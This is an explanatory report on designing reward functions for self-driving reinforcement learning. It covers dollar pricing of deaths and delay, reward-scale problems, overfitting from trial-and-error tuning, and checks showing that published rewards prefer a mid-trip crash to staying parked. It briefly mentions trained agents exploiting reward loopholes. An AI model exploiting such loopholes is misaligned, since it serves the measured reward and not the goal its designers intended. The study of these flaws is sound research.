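Money is the best answer to the problem of units, because if every outcome has a price, the designer can add the prices up without any weights. Knox and colleagues propose a reward equal to the change in expected net profit across all stakeholders, and they would price non-financial outcomes by what people are willing to pay. In 2022 they knew of no driving controller trained on such a reward.

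Governments have calculated this way for decades when deciding which roads to build. The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) uses a value of a statistical life, which USDOT (2013) defines as the total amount people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, the value is $14.2 million. *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (USDOT, 2021) currently gives that figure for analyses in 2025 dollars, and $13.7 million for analyses in 2024 dollars.

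USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) values time at $21.80 per person-hour, also in 2024 dollars. One of its worked examples is a level crossing where seven people have died in ten years and 1,000 cars a day wait for two minutes. With 1.52 people per car, a bridge would save time worth $403,155 a year and prevent deaths valued at $9.59 million a year, and the analyst adds the two.

The same prices give a driving reward. A delay of one 0.1-second step costs a single passenger

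$$\frac{\$21.80}{36{,}000} \approx \$0.0006$$

and a death costs $13.7 million, about 23 billion times as much. One death therefore equals 72 years of delay for one person. Saving a passenger one minute is worth 36 cents, which justifies an added risk of death of at most 1 in 38 million.

These figures can be used to check a hand-chosen reward. *LeTS-Drive* gives hitting a pedestrian at 10 m/s (36 km/h) the same penalty as 28 hours of delay. At the official prices and with one person in the car, that would be right only if one such collision in 22,500 were fatal and the rest did no harm. This is one of the heaviest collision penalties in the table.

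### Learning from such prices

A reward function that prices every outcome correctly in dollars may still be very hard to learn from. PPO and similar algorithms train a network to predict the return, and they adjust it after each wrong prediction by an amount that depends on the size of the error. If nearly all returns differ by cents and one differs by millions of dollars, no size of adjustment suits both.

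van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, show why. In a typical network, doubling the size of the numbers to be predicted doubles the adjustments to the last layer but quadruples those to the layers below. One huge value can therefore wreck what the network has learned from thousands of ordinary ones. In one of their tests, a network had to learn numbers between 0 and 1,023, with an example of 65,535 once every thousand. To survive the rare large number, ordinary training had to use small adjustments, and it made almost no progress on the others in between. The rare number was only 64 times the largest ordinary one, whereas a death costs 23 billion times as much as a step of delay.

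The crudest remedy is to cap large rewards. DQN, an early system that learned to play many Atari video games, treated every reward above 1 as 1. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a ghost worth up to 1,600 points counted the same as a pellet worth 25. If a designer capped a money-based driving reward at one dollar, a death would count the same as 165 seconds of one passenger's time.

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed a gentler method, Pop-Art. It tracks the average and spread of the returns, trains the network on rescaled values, and adjusts the last layer so that rescaling doesn't change the network's existing predictions. They tested it on 57 Atari games without capping the rewards. Pop-Art did at least as well as the capped version on 32 games and worse on the other 25, but in *Ms. Pac-Man* the agent learned to hunt ghosts. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) later extended the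 method to the family of algorithms that includes PPO.

Current algorithms still have trouble with the scale of rewards. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports tests on Catch, a toy game, in which only the size of the rewards changed. A standard algorithm scored 0.99 with normal rewards and 0.002 with rewards 1,000 times larger, and adding Pop-Art raised the second score to almost 1. With rewards 1,000 times smaller, the algorithm scored below 0.01 with or without Pop-Art. In expected-utility theory, all three reward scales express the same goal because the unit of utility is arbitrary.

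Rescaling also leaves the ratio between the prices unchanged. If one return in 100 million includes a death, the standard deviation of the returns is about $1,370. Pop-Art divides by that figure, which shrinks a one-minute delay to less than 0.0003, so the delay will have little effect on what the network learns.

A square root would narrow the ratio. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) tested a function of this kind, which replaces a value $x$ by

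$$f(x) = \text{sign}(x)\left(\sqrt{|x|+1} - 1\right)$$

Rescaling turns the $13.7 million for a death into about 3,700 and the 36 cents for a minute into about 0.17. A learner that averages these rescaled values would accept about 1,700 times as much risk of death to save a minute as the original prices justify.

The usual discount factor also distorts the prices. At 0.99 per step, the value in *CaRL*, even an endless delay costs one passenger only 6 cents. If the reward counted only delays and deaths, a car with a 1 in 200 million chance of killing someone as it pulled out would therefore stay parked forever. USDOT discounts by 7% a year, or a factor of about 0.9999999998 per step.

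Deaths are also rare. To learn that a manoeuvre carries a 1 in 38 million risk of death, the car would have to try it tens of millions of times for each death that occurred. The main *CaRL* training run had 300 million time steps for everything the car had to learn.

A designer could avoid much of this by penalizing risk instead of deaths. A step with a one in a billion chance of killing someone would cost 1.4 cents, the same as 23 steps of delay, and the learner would receive that penalty every time it took the risk. The designer would then need an estimate of the risk in each situation, and any error in that estimate would carry over into the reward.

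### What prices leave open

Even official prices are uncertain. USDOT (2008) set the value of a statistical life at $5.8 million, but told analysts to repeat their calculations with $3.2 million and $8.4 million because of the "necessary imprecision" of any such figure. This uncertainty is small compared with the differences between existing rewards, which vary by factors of thousands, but the acceptable risk for saving one minute would still be 2.6 times higher at $3.2 million than at $8.4 million.

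The dollar value of time depends on the trip and the place. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, compares its value of $16.45 per person-hour, in 2021 dollars, with the federal $21.80. Inflation accounts for roughly half of the gap. The federal guidance uses $28.20 for personal travel between cities and recommends doubling the value for time spent waiting. A controller whose reward used these figures would take more risk to save time on a trip to another city than on one across town.

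Official prices also change with politics. USDOT's guidance of May 2025 removed its values for carbon dioxide, in line with an executive order. California still values carbon dioxide at $48 a ton, so a designer who uses official prices still has to choose which government's to use.

Willingness to pay also depends on wealth. USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* sets the value of time as a percentage of hourly income. An average income is adequate for a road that thousands of people use. If a car applied the same rule to its own passenger, it would take more risks for a surgeon than for a cleaner, and some of those risks would fall on pedestrians who gain nothing if the surgeon arrives early. Adding up costs and benefits across all stakeholders hides this difference between who benefits and who bears the risk, because a dollar gained by one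 person cancels a dollar lost by another.

When the reward is based on prices, breaking a law counts only as the expected fine. Suppose an illegal turn carries a $100 fine and the police catch one driver in a hundred. The expected fine is $1, so a car trained on these prices makes the turn whenever it harms nobody and saves a lone passenger more than 165 seconds. A society that wants cars to obey the law even when breaking it is worth more than the expected fine must add a further penalty for lawbreaking, and no market or government table gives the size of that penalty.

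## How is a reward tuned by trial and error, and what does the tuning do to it?

Designers who cannot calculate the weights in a reward function adjust them after watching what the trained car does. Knox and colleagues call this trial-and-error reward design.

### One round of tuning

The first version is usually a weighted sum. Suppose a designer adds 1 for every metre of progress and subtracts 10 for a collision. After training, the car drives fast but clips parked vehicles. The designer decides the collision penalty is too small, raises it to 200 and trains a new car from scratch. This one never leaves its parking space, because early in training almost every attempt to move ended in a crash. The designer adds a reward for matching a target speed. The next car moves but tailgates, since slowing down for traffic loses reward, so the designer adds a penalty for short headway. After four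 rounds the function has four terms, and the designer chose most of the numbers to correct faults caused by earlier ones.

It is hard to tell whether the reward is at fault, because poor training settings can produce the same symptoms. A designer could easily spend weeks adjusting the reward when the settings are the problem. When Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, the earlier CARLA controller, it reached an average driving score of 22 with its original settings. With the same reward but settings borrowed from work on Atari games, it reached 33. When they borrowed only the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network, the score fell to 2.

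Every round also needs a new training run. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this as the reason the process is slow and costly. Even with a sped-up simulator, Jaeger and colleagues needed 32 hours on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, to reproduce Roach with 10 million steps of driving. Trying three values for each of five weights would take 243 such runs, or 324 days on that chip. A person tuning by hand tries far fewer combinations. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers also train for less time while tuning than after settling on a reward, so they may pick weights that suit short training.

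Random variation between training runs makes it hard to tell whether a change to the reward helped. Roach's average score of 22 had a standard deviation of 14 across runs that differed only in their random numbers. If a designer trains one car before a change and one after it, their scores could easily differ by 15 points even if the change did nothing. With five runs before and five after, the designer could reliably detect only an improvement of about 18 points or more, enough to nearly double the score. Those ten runs would take 320 hours on the chip.

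### How common the practice is

Knox and colleagues asked the designers of published driving rewards how they had designed them. All eight groups that described their process had started with a weighted sum, then changed its weights or terms by hand until the car drove satisfactorily. The other 11 publications in the review do not firmly establish whether their rewards were designed by trial and error, but Knox and colleagues suspect that they were wherever a paper presents a reward without explaining its origin.

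Reward designers outside driving also use trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two American universities, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year. Half had most recently worked on a robotics task. Twenty-two of the 24 (92%) had refined their latest reward by trial and error.

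In the survey, 18 respondents judged their attempts by watching the agent after training, 12 by watching it during training, and 15 by plotting some measure of performance. Six plotted the return under the reward they were changing, which is a poor guide because doubling every weight doubles the return without changing behaviour. Only two scored example episodes, although a designer can do that before training anything.

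When performance stalled at an unsatisfactory level, 13 respondents changed the reward and 11 changed the algorithm or its settings (they could choose both answers). Seven had found an agent exploiting a loophole and changed the reward to close it. Fifteen had started with a reward function that someone else had written, and some of those rewards had presumably been tuned in the same way with a different algorithm.

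### A small world for testing rewards

This borrowing would be harmless if a good reward function worked equally well with every algorithm. Booth and colleagues tested whether it does. They describe a reward as overfitted when it does better than an alternative under the conditions used for tuning and worse over a wider range of conditions:

$$J(r_1, D_1) > J(r_2, D_1) \quad \text{but} \quad J(r_1, D) < J(r_2, D)$$

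Here $J(r, D)$ is the average task metric of agents trained on reward $r$ under conditions $D$, which include the algorithm, its settings and the environment. $D_1$ stands for the conditions during tuning and $D$ for the wider range of conditions.

A driving simulator is too slow for thousands of training runs, so they used Hungry Thirsty, a game on a 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 grid. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and walls block some of the paths between squares. An episode lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. Thirst returns with a 10% probability at each step and lasts until the agent drinks. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so a good agent goes back and forth between water and food.

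A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. The task metric can serve as the reward, with 1 for each step the agent is fed and 0 otherwise. Other choices can speed up learning. For example, a small reward for not being thirsty encourages the agent to find the water.

### One reward under different training conditions

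Booth and colleagues chose each of the four numbers from nine values between −1 and 1. They discarded some combinations that obviously reward an agent for staying at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation. They then repeated the training with other discount factors and another learning rate, and ranked the rewards by the total time the agents stayed fed during training.

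They used Kendall's tau to compare two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Conditions compared | Rewards | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
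| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |

A tau of 0.07 means that, ignoring ties, the better of two randomly chosen rewards at a discount factor of 0.99 is also the better one at 0.8 about 53.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

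One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in every other situation. Agents trained on it were fed for about 47 of the 200 steps in an average episode when the discount factor was 0.8, but for only about 6 when it was 0.99. This may be partly because the discounted sum of a long series of −1s is −5 at the lower discount factor and approaches −100 at the higher one, so the agent needs more updates before its estimates are right.

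The problem is probably somewhat smaller than these correlations suggest. Changing the discount factor also changes which behaviour has the highest return, so part of the disagreement comes from the task and not from the learning. Ten runs per reward also leave some noise in each ranking, which lowers the correlations. Booth and colleagues checked the most extreme cases with 1,000 further runs each and still found those differences.

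In 16 of 18 tests with 1,000 runs per reward, the best reward for one condition beat each of the top three from another condition. Both exceptions involved the same reward, which gave 0.5 when the agent was fed and −0.05 when it was hungry. It was the best reward at a discount factor of 0.99, and in the repeated runs it scored at least as well as the rewards first ranked best at 0.8 and 0.5. This reward is the task metric multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05. Because every episode lasts 200 steps, neither change affects which behaviour is best. Even this reward did not work well in every condition. At the higher learning rate it scored about 54,000, while the best reward scored about 77,000.

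To compare algorithms, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 107 hand-written rewards, using Q-learning and three algorithms based on neural networks: DDQN, A2C and PPO. They used fewer rewards for this comparison because each training run took between 3 and 11 minutes. DDQN estimates the value of each action, as Q-learning does, while A2C and PPO adjust a policy directly. Only A2C and PPO produced noticeably similar rankings of the rewards, and the task metric was the best reward for both. With so few rewards, chance alone typically shifts the rank correlation tau by about 0.07, so the values near zero cannot rule out a weak relationship.

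In the most striking case, agents trained with DDQN were fed for 232,055 steps over 5,000 episodes, while agents trained with A2C on the same reward were fed for only 107 steps. In thirty further runs, the gap narrowed to about 139,000 steps against 15,000. Some narrowing was to be expected because Booth and colleagues had picked the pair for its extreme difference, but the DDQN agents were still fed for about nine times as many steps.

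Overfitting is also a problem for papers that compare algorithms. If a team tunes a reward with its own algorithm and then trains a rival algorithm on it, the rival is at a disadvantage. Similarly, when researchers remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it helped, performance may drop only because they tuned the reward with that component in place. Jaeger and colleagues found a similar effect in driving, where changing one training setting reversed the ranking of two rewards.

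*Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) reports related results from LunarLander, a simulation in which the agent lands a spacecraft. The best reward weight for distance depended strongly on the algorithm's settings, the best weights for velocity depended on them less, and the best weight for tilt hardly depended on them at all. Adjusting the weights and settings together worked as well as or better than adjusting either alone, and the results varied much less between runs. A designer who tunes the reward and the algorithm one after the other may therefore miss the best combination.

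### Thirty people write a reward

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people do the tuning. The participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates from four American research universities, all with experience of reinforcement learning. Each had about an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty, and had to train at least three agents. They thought aloud as they worked. Each was paid $40, and those with the ten best agents received a further $10. The first 12 participants worked on the larger grid and struggled, so the other 18 used the smaller one.

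The participants could have used the task metric as their reward, since all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 29 of the 30 added hints. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and only two kept their first.

To test the submitted rewards, Booth and colleagues calculated the best behaviour under each one without using a learning algorithm. They called a reward valid if this behaviour kept the agent fed for as long as the best behaviour under the task metric did. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were valid when they were as far apart as possible. The other 16, or 53%, failed to express the task in at least some layouts, even though the designers knew the metric and had only four numbers to choose.

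This failure may be partly due to which layouts the participants happened to see. The program placed the food and water at random for each new agent. Someone who trained four agents had about a one in five chance of never seeing the food and water in opposite corners. A designer who tunes a driving reward in one simulated town likewise cannot see how it works on kinds of road that the town lacks. The test also used each participant's own discount factor, and a poorly chosen one could make a reasonable reward fail.

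Many participants had also discarded a reward that worked better than the one they submitted. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a submission as overfitted if, with at least one of these algorithms, an earlier attempt by the same person beat it by 20,000 or more fed steps over 5,000 episodes (4 per episode). By this measure, 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfitted their reward. The count excludes people who tried only one reward or whose submission failed even in the easy layouts.

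Participant 20, for example, tried a reward with values between −0.1 and 1, which scored 138,092 with DDQN. The participant finally submitted one with values between −5 and 100, which scored 1,031.

The 68% is a generous count because, with about four rewards per person and three algorithms, an earlier reward will often beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm by chance. Under a stricter measure, which compares averages across all three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants had overfitted. Neither measure checks whether the submitted reward really was better with the participant's own algorithm and settings, which the formal definition of overfitting requires. The figures therefore show that people often end up with a reward worse than one they had already tried. Overfitting is one possible reason, and misreading a noisy result is another.

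### How a sensible ranking produced a bad reward

Most of the invalid rewards arose because participants chose their numbers by judging how good each situation was, as 25 of the 30 did. Participant 25, for example, ranked being neither hungry nor thirsty best, then being only hungry, then being only thirsty, and being both worst. The table shows the resulting reward beside the task metric and participant 23's submission.

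| Situation | Task metric | Participant 25 | Participant 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Under participant 25's reward, the agent's best plan is to stand at the water and drink forever, because the agent maximises its total reward over an episode. This is so although the numbers look reasonable as a ranking of situations.

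For example, suppose the agent makes a round trip from the water to food nine steps away, the longest distance on the small grid, and by luck does not become thirsty on the way there.

- The walk to the food takes 9 steps at 0.3 each, which adds 2.7.
- The agent then eats for 10 steps on average before thirst returns. Nine of them earn 1 and the last earns −0.35, for a total of 8.65.
- The walk back, hungry and thirsty, takes 9 steps at −1 each and subtracts 9.
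- One drink at the water earns 0.3.

The trip earns 2.65 in 29 steps. An agent that stays at the water and drinks at every step earns 0.3 on most steps. Even if it gets thirsty between drinks and loses 1 on about one step in eleven, it collects about 5.3 over the same 29 steps, twice as much as the traveller. The actual gap is larger, because thirst returns before the traveller reaches the food on about 61% of outward walks. Under the task metric, however, the traveller earns 10 and the drinker earns nothing.

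The fault is the reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. Participant 25 meant it to mark this situation as fairly good, but rewards are summed over 200 steps, so the agent could keep collecting it without ever eating. A driving reward has the same fault if it gives points for being in the middle of the lane and a car can earn them while parked.

Only nine participants mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits a situation. One of them, participant 23, pointed out that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, and that a penalty for being both hungry and thirsty made it worse. The reward this participant submitted has both features and fails when food and water are in opposite corners.

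Inexperience alone doesn't explain the habit. Booth and colleagues note that Knox and Peter Stone had earlier found it in non-experts who were training an agent by giving it feedback. The participants in Booth's study had studied or used reinforcement learning, and they made the same mistake when writing a reward formula.

### Rules of thumb

The participants explained their choices with a mixture of reasoning, hearsay and guesswork, often switching from one to another. Participant 25 scaled the rewards after hearing that scaling was "pretty important". Participant 27 wanted a very large scaling factor because the agent might rarely come across food. Participant 28 set the worst situation to −1, the best to 1 and a middling one to −0.25, then gave the last one "some arbitrary small value".

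About half the participants named a specific error before they changed a reward. Participant 5, for instance, realised that a heavy penalty for being hungry and thirsty also applied all the way back to the water. Tuning this way can improve a designer's understanding of the task. Designers learn much less from changing a number to see what happens, particularly when training is as noisy as it is in CARLA.

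Small changes to a reward can greatly affect its results. Participant 28 submitted a reward that averaged 8,793 across the three standard algorithms. An earlier attempt, which differed by 0.05 in one number and 0.25 in another, averaged 35,367. This fourfold difference is not apparent from the numbers in the two rewards.

A later experiment directly tested how well people can judge a reward by reading it. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) showed 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty and asked which of each pair would produce the better agent. The reward functions were the earlier participants' attempts or rescaled versions of them. To determine the correct answers, the researchers averaged results over three algorithms and many settings, so a reward was unlikely to win because it suited one particular algorithm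 or setting.

When the practitioners saw only the numbers, they chose correctly 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. One said it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". When they also saw a score for how well each reward agreed with an expert's ranking of 12 recorded episodes, they chose correctly 93% of the time. Adding a chart of the disagreements raised this to 95%.

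The score is based on Kendall's tau and compares the expert's ranking of episodes with their ranking by return under the reward. In this experiment the expert's ranking came from the task metric, so it had no errors and required no human time. Ranking drives is harder, since people may disagree about whether a slow, smooth trip is better than a fast, jerky one.

Muslimani and colleagues studied how people choose between finished rewards, not how they tune new ones, and nobody seems to have repeated the 30-participant experiment. Both studies used the same small game, and the 30 participants were mostly students who had one hour. Driving researchers have months, and they know their simulators well. But a driving reward has more terms, a training run takes a day or more instead of minutes, and designers have no agreed task metric to copy. The game results show that experienced people can get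 even four numbers wrong, but not how many driving rewards are overfitted.

### When tuning is legitimate

Knox and colleagues object to trial-and-error design partly because a reward function defines the problem that the algorithm has to solve, and designers should not change the problem to make their solution look better. But they see one practical benefit. Published driving controllers show no blatantly catastrophic loopholes, perhaps because designers noticed such behaviour during tuning and changed the reward. Subtler faults are more likely to survive, since a designer stops tuning when the car looks good enough.

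They consider trial and error appropriate in two cases. The first is tuning a shaping reward, which is extra reward that helps the agent learn but isn't part of the goal. Shaping is part of the solution method, like the learning rate, so a designer may adjust it to suit the algorithm. This requires keeping the shaping reward separate from the reward that defines the task. Of the eight designers in their detailed sample who used shaping, none described doing this.

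In the second case, the designer learns something about the task from the agent's behaviour. Suppose a car passes 20 centimetres from cyclists without touching them, and the designer realises that the reward ignores how frightening this is. Adding a penalty for it corrects the description of good driving, and the penalty would belong there whichever algorithm the designer used. Suppose instead that a car never leaves its parking space and the designer cuts the collision penalty to get it moving. This makes the description worse, because crashes are as serious as before. Knox and colleagues suggest lowering the penalty only temporarily and raising it to its proper value as the car improves.

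Booth and colleagues likewise recommend defining two rewards, one that states the problem and one that is a setting of the algorithm. Researchers could then tune the second as much as they liked and compare algorithms by the first. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox advises plotting both the true return and the return with shaping during training. If the return with shaping keeps rising while the true return stalls or falls, the agent is getting better at earning the shaping rewards but not at the task.

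Knox also sketched a possible best practice for reward design. The designer lists the few outcomes that separate success from failure, finds a measure of each that adds up correctly over an episode, and combines the measures in a weighted sum. The designer then adjusts the weights until the sum ranks outcomes, including risky ones, as the people affected would rank them. This is still tuning, but the designer checks the weights against judgements about drives, so the weights don't depend on the choice of algorithm and revising them takes no training time.

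## How can flaws in a driving reward be found?

A designer can find some flaws in a reward function by hand, by imagining a few drives, calculating the return each would earn, and checking whether the better drives earn more. Other flaws appear only after a car has been trained, and the designer then has to work out whether the reward encouraged the bad behaviour or the car learned badly.

### Eight checks

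Knox and colleagues drew up eight checks and applied them to the rewards in their review. A reward that fails any of the upper four checks in this table has a fault. The lower four are warning signs of a possible fault.

| Check | What to look for | Result for published driving rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they leave the best behaviour unchanged | 13 of 19 publications use hints |
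| Preference order | A drive that nearly everyone considers worse but that earns more | 7 of 9 rewards fail |
| Risk tolerance | A crash rate that people would not accept but that earns as much as staying parked | 9 of 9 fail |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in a trained car that raises its return | one mild case |
| Missing outcomes | Something that matters on a drive but has no term | no count |
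| Redundant outcomes | Two terms that measure the same thing | no count |
| Trial-and-error design | Changes to the reward that only serve to make the trained car perform better | all 8 whose designers described their process |
| Incomplete description | No published time step, discount factor, ending conditions or exact reward | 9 of 10 papers |

Redundant terms are easy to create by accident. Suppose a reward has one penalty for collisions and another for repair bills. Both cover damage to the car in a crash, so that damage is counted twice. Deleting the collision penalty would leave injuries to people unpenalized, and deleting the repair penalty would do the same for wear from rough driving. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and damage to the car, then deleting the last part.

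An incomplete description makes a reward harder for outsiders to check. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues documented in detail, only the *CIRL* paper gave everything needed for the calculations below.

### A crash against a parked car

Knox and colleagues check the preference order by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They presume that any stakeholder would prefer the parked car.

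Under the 2017 CARLA reward by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, a crash halfway through a 1 km trip earns the following:

- The 500 metres before the crash add 500.
- Speeding up to 60 km/h adds 3.
- Leaving the lane just before the impact subtracts 2.
- Wrecking the car subtracts 0.00002.

The drive that ends in a crash earns a total of 501, and the parked car earns 0. The 501 relies on Knox and colleagues' doubtful reading of the damage term. Under the reading that penalizes damage most, a crash at 50 km/h subtracts about 42, so the drive still earns about 460.

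Knox and colleagues did the same calculation for nine of their ten rewards, since a collision seems to be impossible in the tenth task. They assumed ideal driving up to the crash, and a trip of 1 km where they had no better figure. Besides rewards from earlier tables, the nine include the highway reward with a bonus for overtaking, the reward from *Learning Hierarchical Behavior and Motion Planning*, and one for a racing video game from *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues, 2018).

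| Reward | Trip | Completed trip | Crash halfway | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2017 | 1 km | 1,003 | 501 | 0 |
| *CIRL*, 2018 | 1 km | 36,000 | 16,900 | 0 |
| Racing game, 2018 | 9.87 km | 1,065,960 | 532,980 | 0 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2019 | 125 m | 1,225 | 602 | −50 |
| Highway with overtaking bonus, 2019 | 1 km | 1,358 | 674 | 0 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues, 2020 | 1 km | 1,200 | 599 | 25 |
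| *Learning Hierarchical Behavior*, 2020 | 1 km | 550 | 175 | −3,711 |
| Isele and colleagues, 2018 | 20 m | 0.8 | −10.1 | −1 |
| *LeTS-Drive*, 2019 | 40 m | −31 | −2,342 | −120 |

Knox and colleagues report −516 for the *LeTS-Drive* crash, but that figure leaves out the speed at impact. The −2,342 in the table includes their stated speed of 1.35 m/s and is the only value that fits their later results.

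Only the last two rewards rank the parked car above the crash. Neither adds anything for distance or speed, so a car that crashes halfway has gained nothing to offset the penalty. In the other seven, the reward for half a trip of good driving is many times larger than the crash penalty. The 2020 planner's reward is the oddest because it subtracts so much for falling short of the target speed that a parked car loses 3,711, whereas a car that crashed the moment it set off would lose only about 50.

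The result depends on the length of the trip. A car under the *CIRL* reward earns 60 per step at 60 km/h. Knox and colleagues put the penalty for a crash at 1,100, including a second in the opposite lane, so the car makes up for it in about 18 steps, or 31 metres. The reward would therefore pass the check on a 50-metre trip. A designer has to use trips as long as the ones the car will drive.

These sums leave out discounting because Knox and colleagues regard it as an aid to learning, not part of a trip's value. Including it would not fix the CARLA reward. At 30 km/h and a discount factor of 0.99, the 500 metres before the crash are worth about 83 at the start, while the crash is a minute away and so counts for almost nothing.

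Newer rewards fail too. Li and colleagues (2026) give 1 point per metre and subtract 40 for a collision, so a crash after 500 metres of good driving leaves at least 460 points. In *CaRL*, Jaeger and colleagues give 100 points for a whole route and subtract 1 for a collision, so a crash halfway leaves 49.

None of this means that the trained car will set out to crash, because a completed trip earns more than either alternative. The wrong order matters when the car can't be sure of completing the trip. Suppose a car under the *CaRL* reward is stuck behind an obstacle halfway along its route, and its only way past ends in a collision nine times out of ten. Waiting earns nothing more. Trying earns, on average,

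$$0.1 \times 50 - 0.9 \times 1 = 4.1$$

so the policy with the higher return tries. Discounting narrows the margin but does not reverse it if the rest of the route takes half a minute.

### How many safe trips make up for a crash?

The two rewards that pass this comparison may still tolerate far too many crashes. To find out how many, Knox and colleagues look for the indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. They use the continuity condition from expected-utility theory. If a trip succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise ends in a crash halfway, the two options are equal when

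$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

where $G$ is the return of each kind of drive. Rearranging gives $N$, the number of safe trips per crash at that point:

$$N = \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{parked}}}$$

A car earns more by driving than by staying put only if it completes more than $N$ safe trips per crash. The crash comes halfway through a trip, so the break-even distance per crash is $N + 0.5$ trip lengths.

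For the junction reward by Isele and colleagues, the formula gives

$$N = \frac{-1 - (-10.1)}{0.8 - (-1)} \approx 5.1$$

A car that crashes on one crossing in seven therefore earns more reward than a car that waits. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the indifference point, where driving and waiting earn the same reward, is one crash every 0.11 km. *LeTS-Drive* has the strictest of the nine rewards, at about 25 safe trips per crash, but its trips are only 40 metres long, so its indifference point is one crash every 1.02 km.

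For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far people drive between police-recorded crashes. They chose American drivers aged 16 and 17, who crash more per kilometre than any other age group, and multiplied their crash rate by 37 to account for illegal drunkenness. Society forbids the drunk teenager to drive and permits the sober one, so they reasoned that the acceptable risk lies between the two. None of the nine rewards sets a stricter standard than the drunk teenager's driving. Even at the *LeTS-Drive* indifference point, a car crashes about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

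The comparison is rough because police never hear of many minor collisions, *LeTS-Drive* moves at walking pace, and a racing game should not be held to the standards of a public road. But these differences would have to explain a gap of at least a factor of 2,000. The seven rewards that rank the crash above the parked car have no indifference point to compare, because under them even a car that crashes on every trip earns more than one that stays parked.

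The time limit also affects the indifference point: a longer limit makes crashing more acceptable, even with the same reward function. Under the junction reward, a parked car loses 1 because Isele and colleagues stop an episode after 20 seconds. They allow 60 seconds at junctions with a blocked view. If nothing else changes, the parked car then loses 3, and $N$ falls from 5.1 to 1.9.

The comparison for *LeTS-Drive* depends even more on the time limit. Knox and colleagues assume that a parked car's trip ends after 120 seconds, although the designers did not treat running out of time as a real ending in training. The reward subtracts 1 for every second of waiting, with no discounting, so after about 39 minutes a parked car has lost more than a crashed one.

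The same algebra shows how large a penalty ought to be. Suppose a designer subtracts an extra amount $C$ for a crash from the CARLA reward. On a 1 km trip, the crash now earns $501 - C$, the parked car earns 0 and a completed trip earns 1,003. To demand $N$ safe trips per crash, the designer needs

$$C = 1003N + 501$$

Because the reward gives 1 per metre, the crash penalty should equal the number of metres the car should cover between crashes. Requiring ten safe trips per crash takes a penalty of about 10,500. Knox and colleagues' figures imply that the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km between crashes, and matching that takes a penalty of about 2 million. Matching the sober teenager's 75,000 km takes about 75 million. Even under the interpretation that makes the original damage penalty largest, it would have to be multiplied by almost 50,000 to match the drunk teenager.

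### Would a realistic penalty keep the car parked?

A penalty of 2 million would keep a car that is still learning to drive parked, like the penalty of 200 in the earlier tuning example. Staying parked would be correct for a car that drives so badly, but it would also prevent the practice the car needs to improve. This is the main objection to requiring that a reward reflect realistic risk tolerance, and Knox and colleagues raise it themselves.

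Besides temporarily reducing the penalty, as already described, they suggest starting from a policy that drives reasonably well. They also point out that a permanently low penalty does not solve the problem, because the right level for learning depends on how well the car drives at the time.

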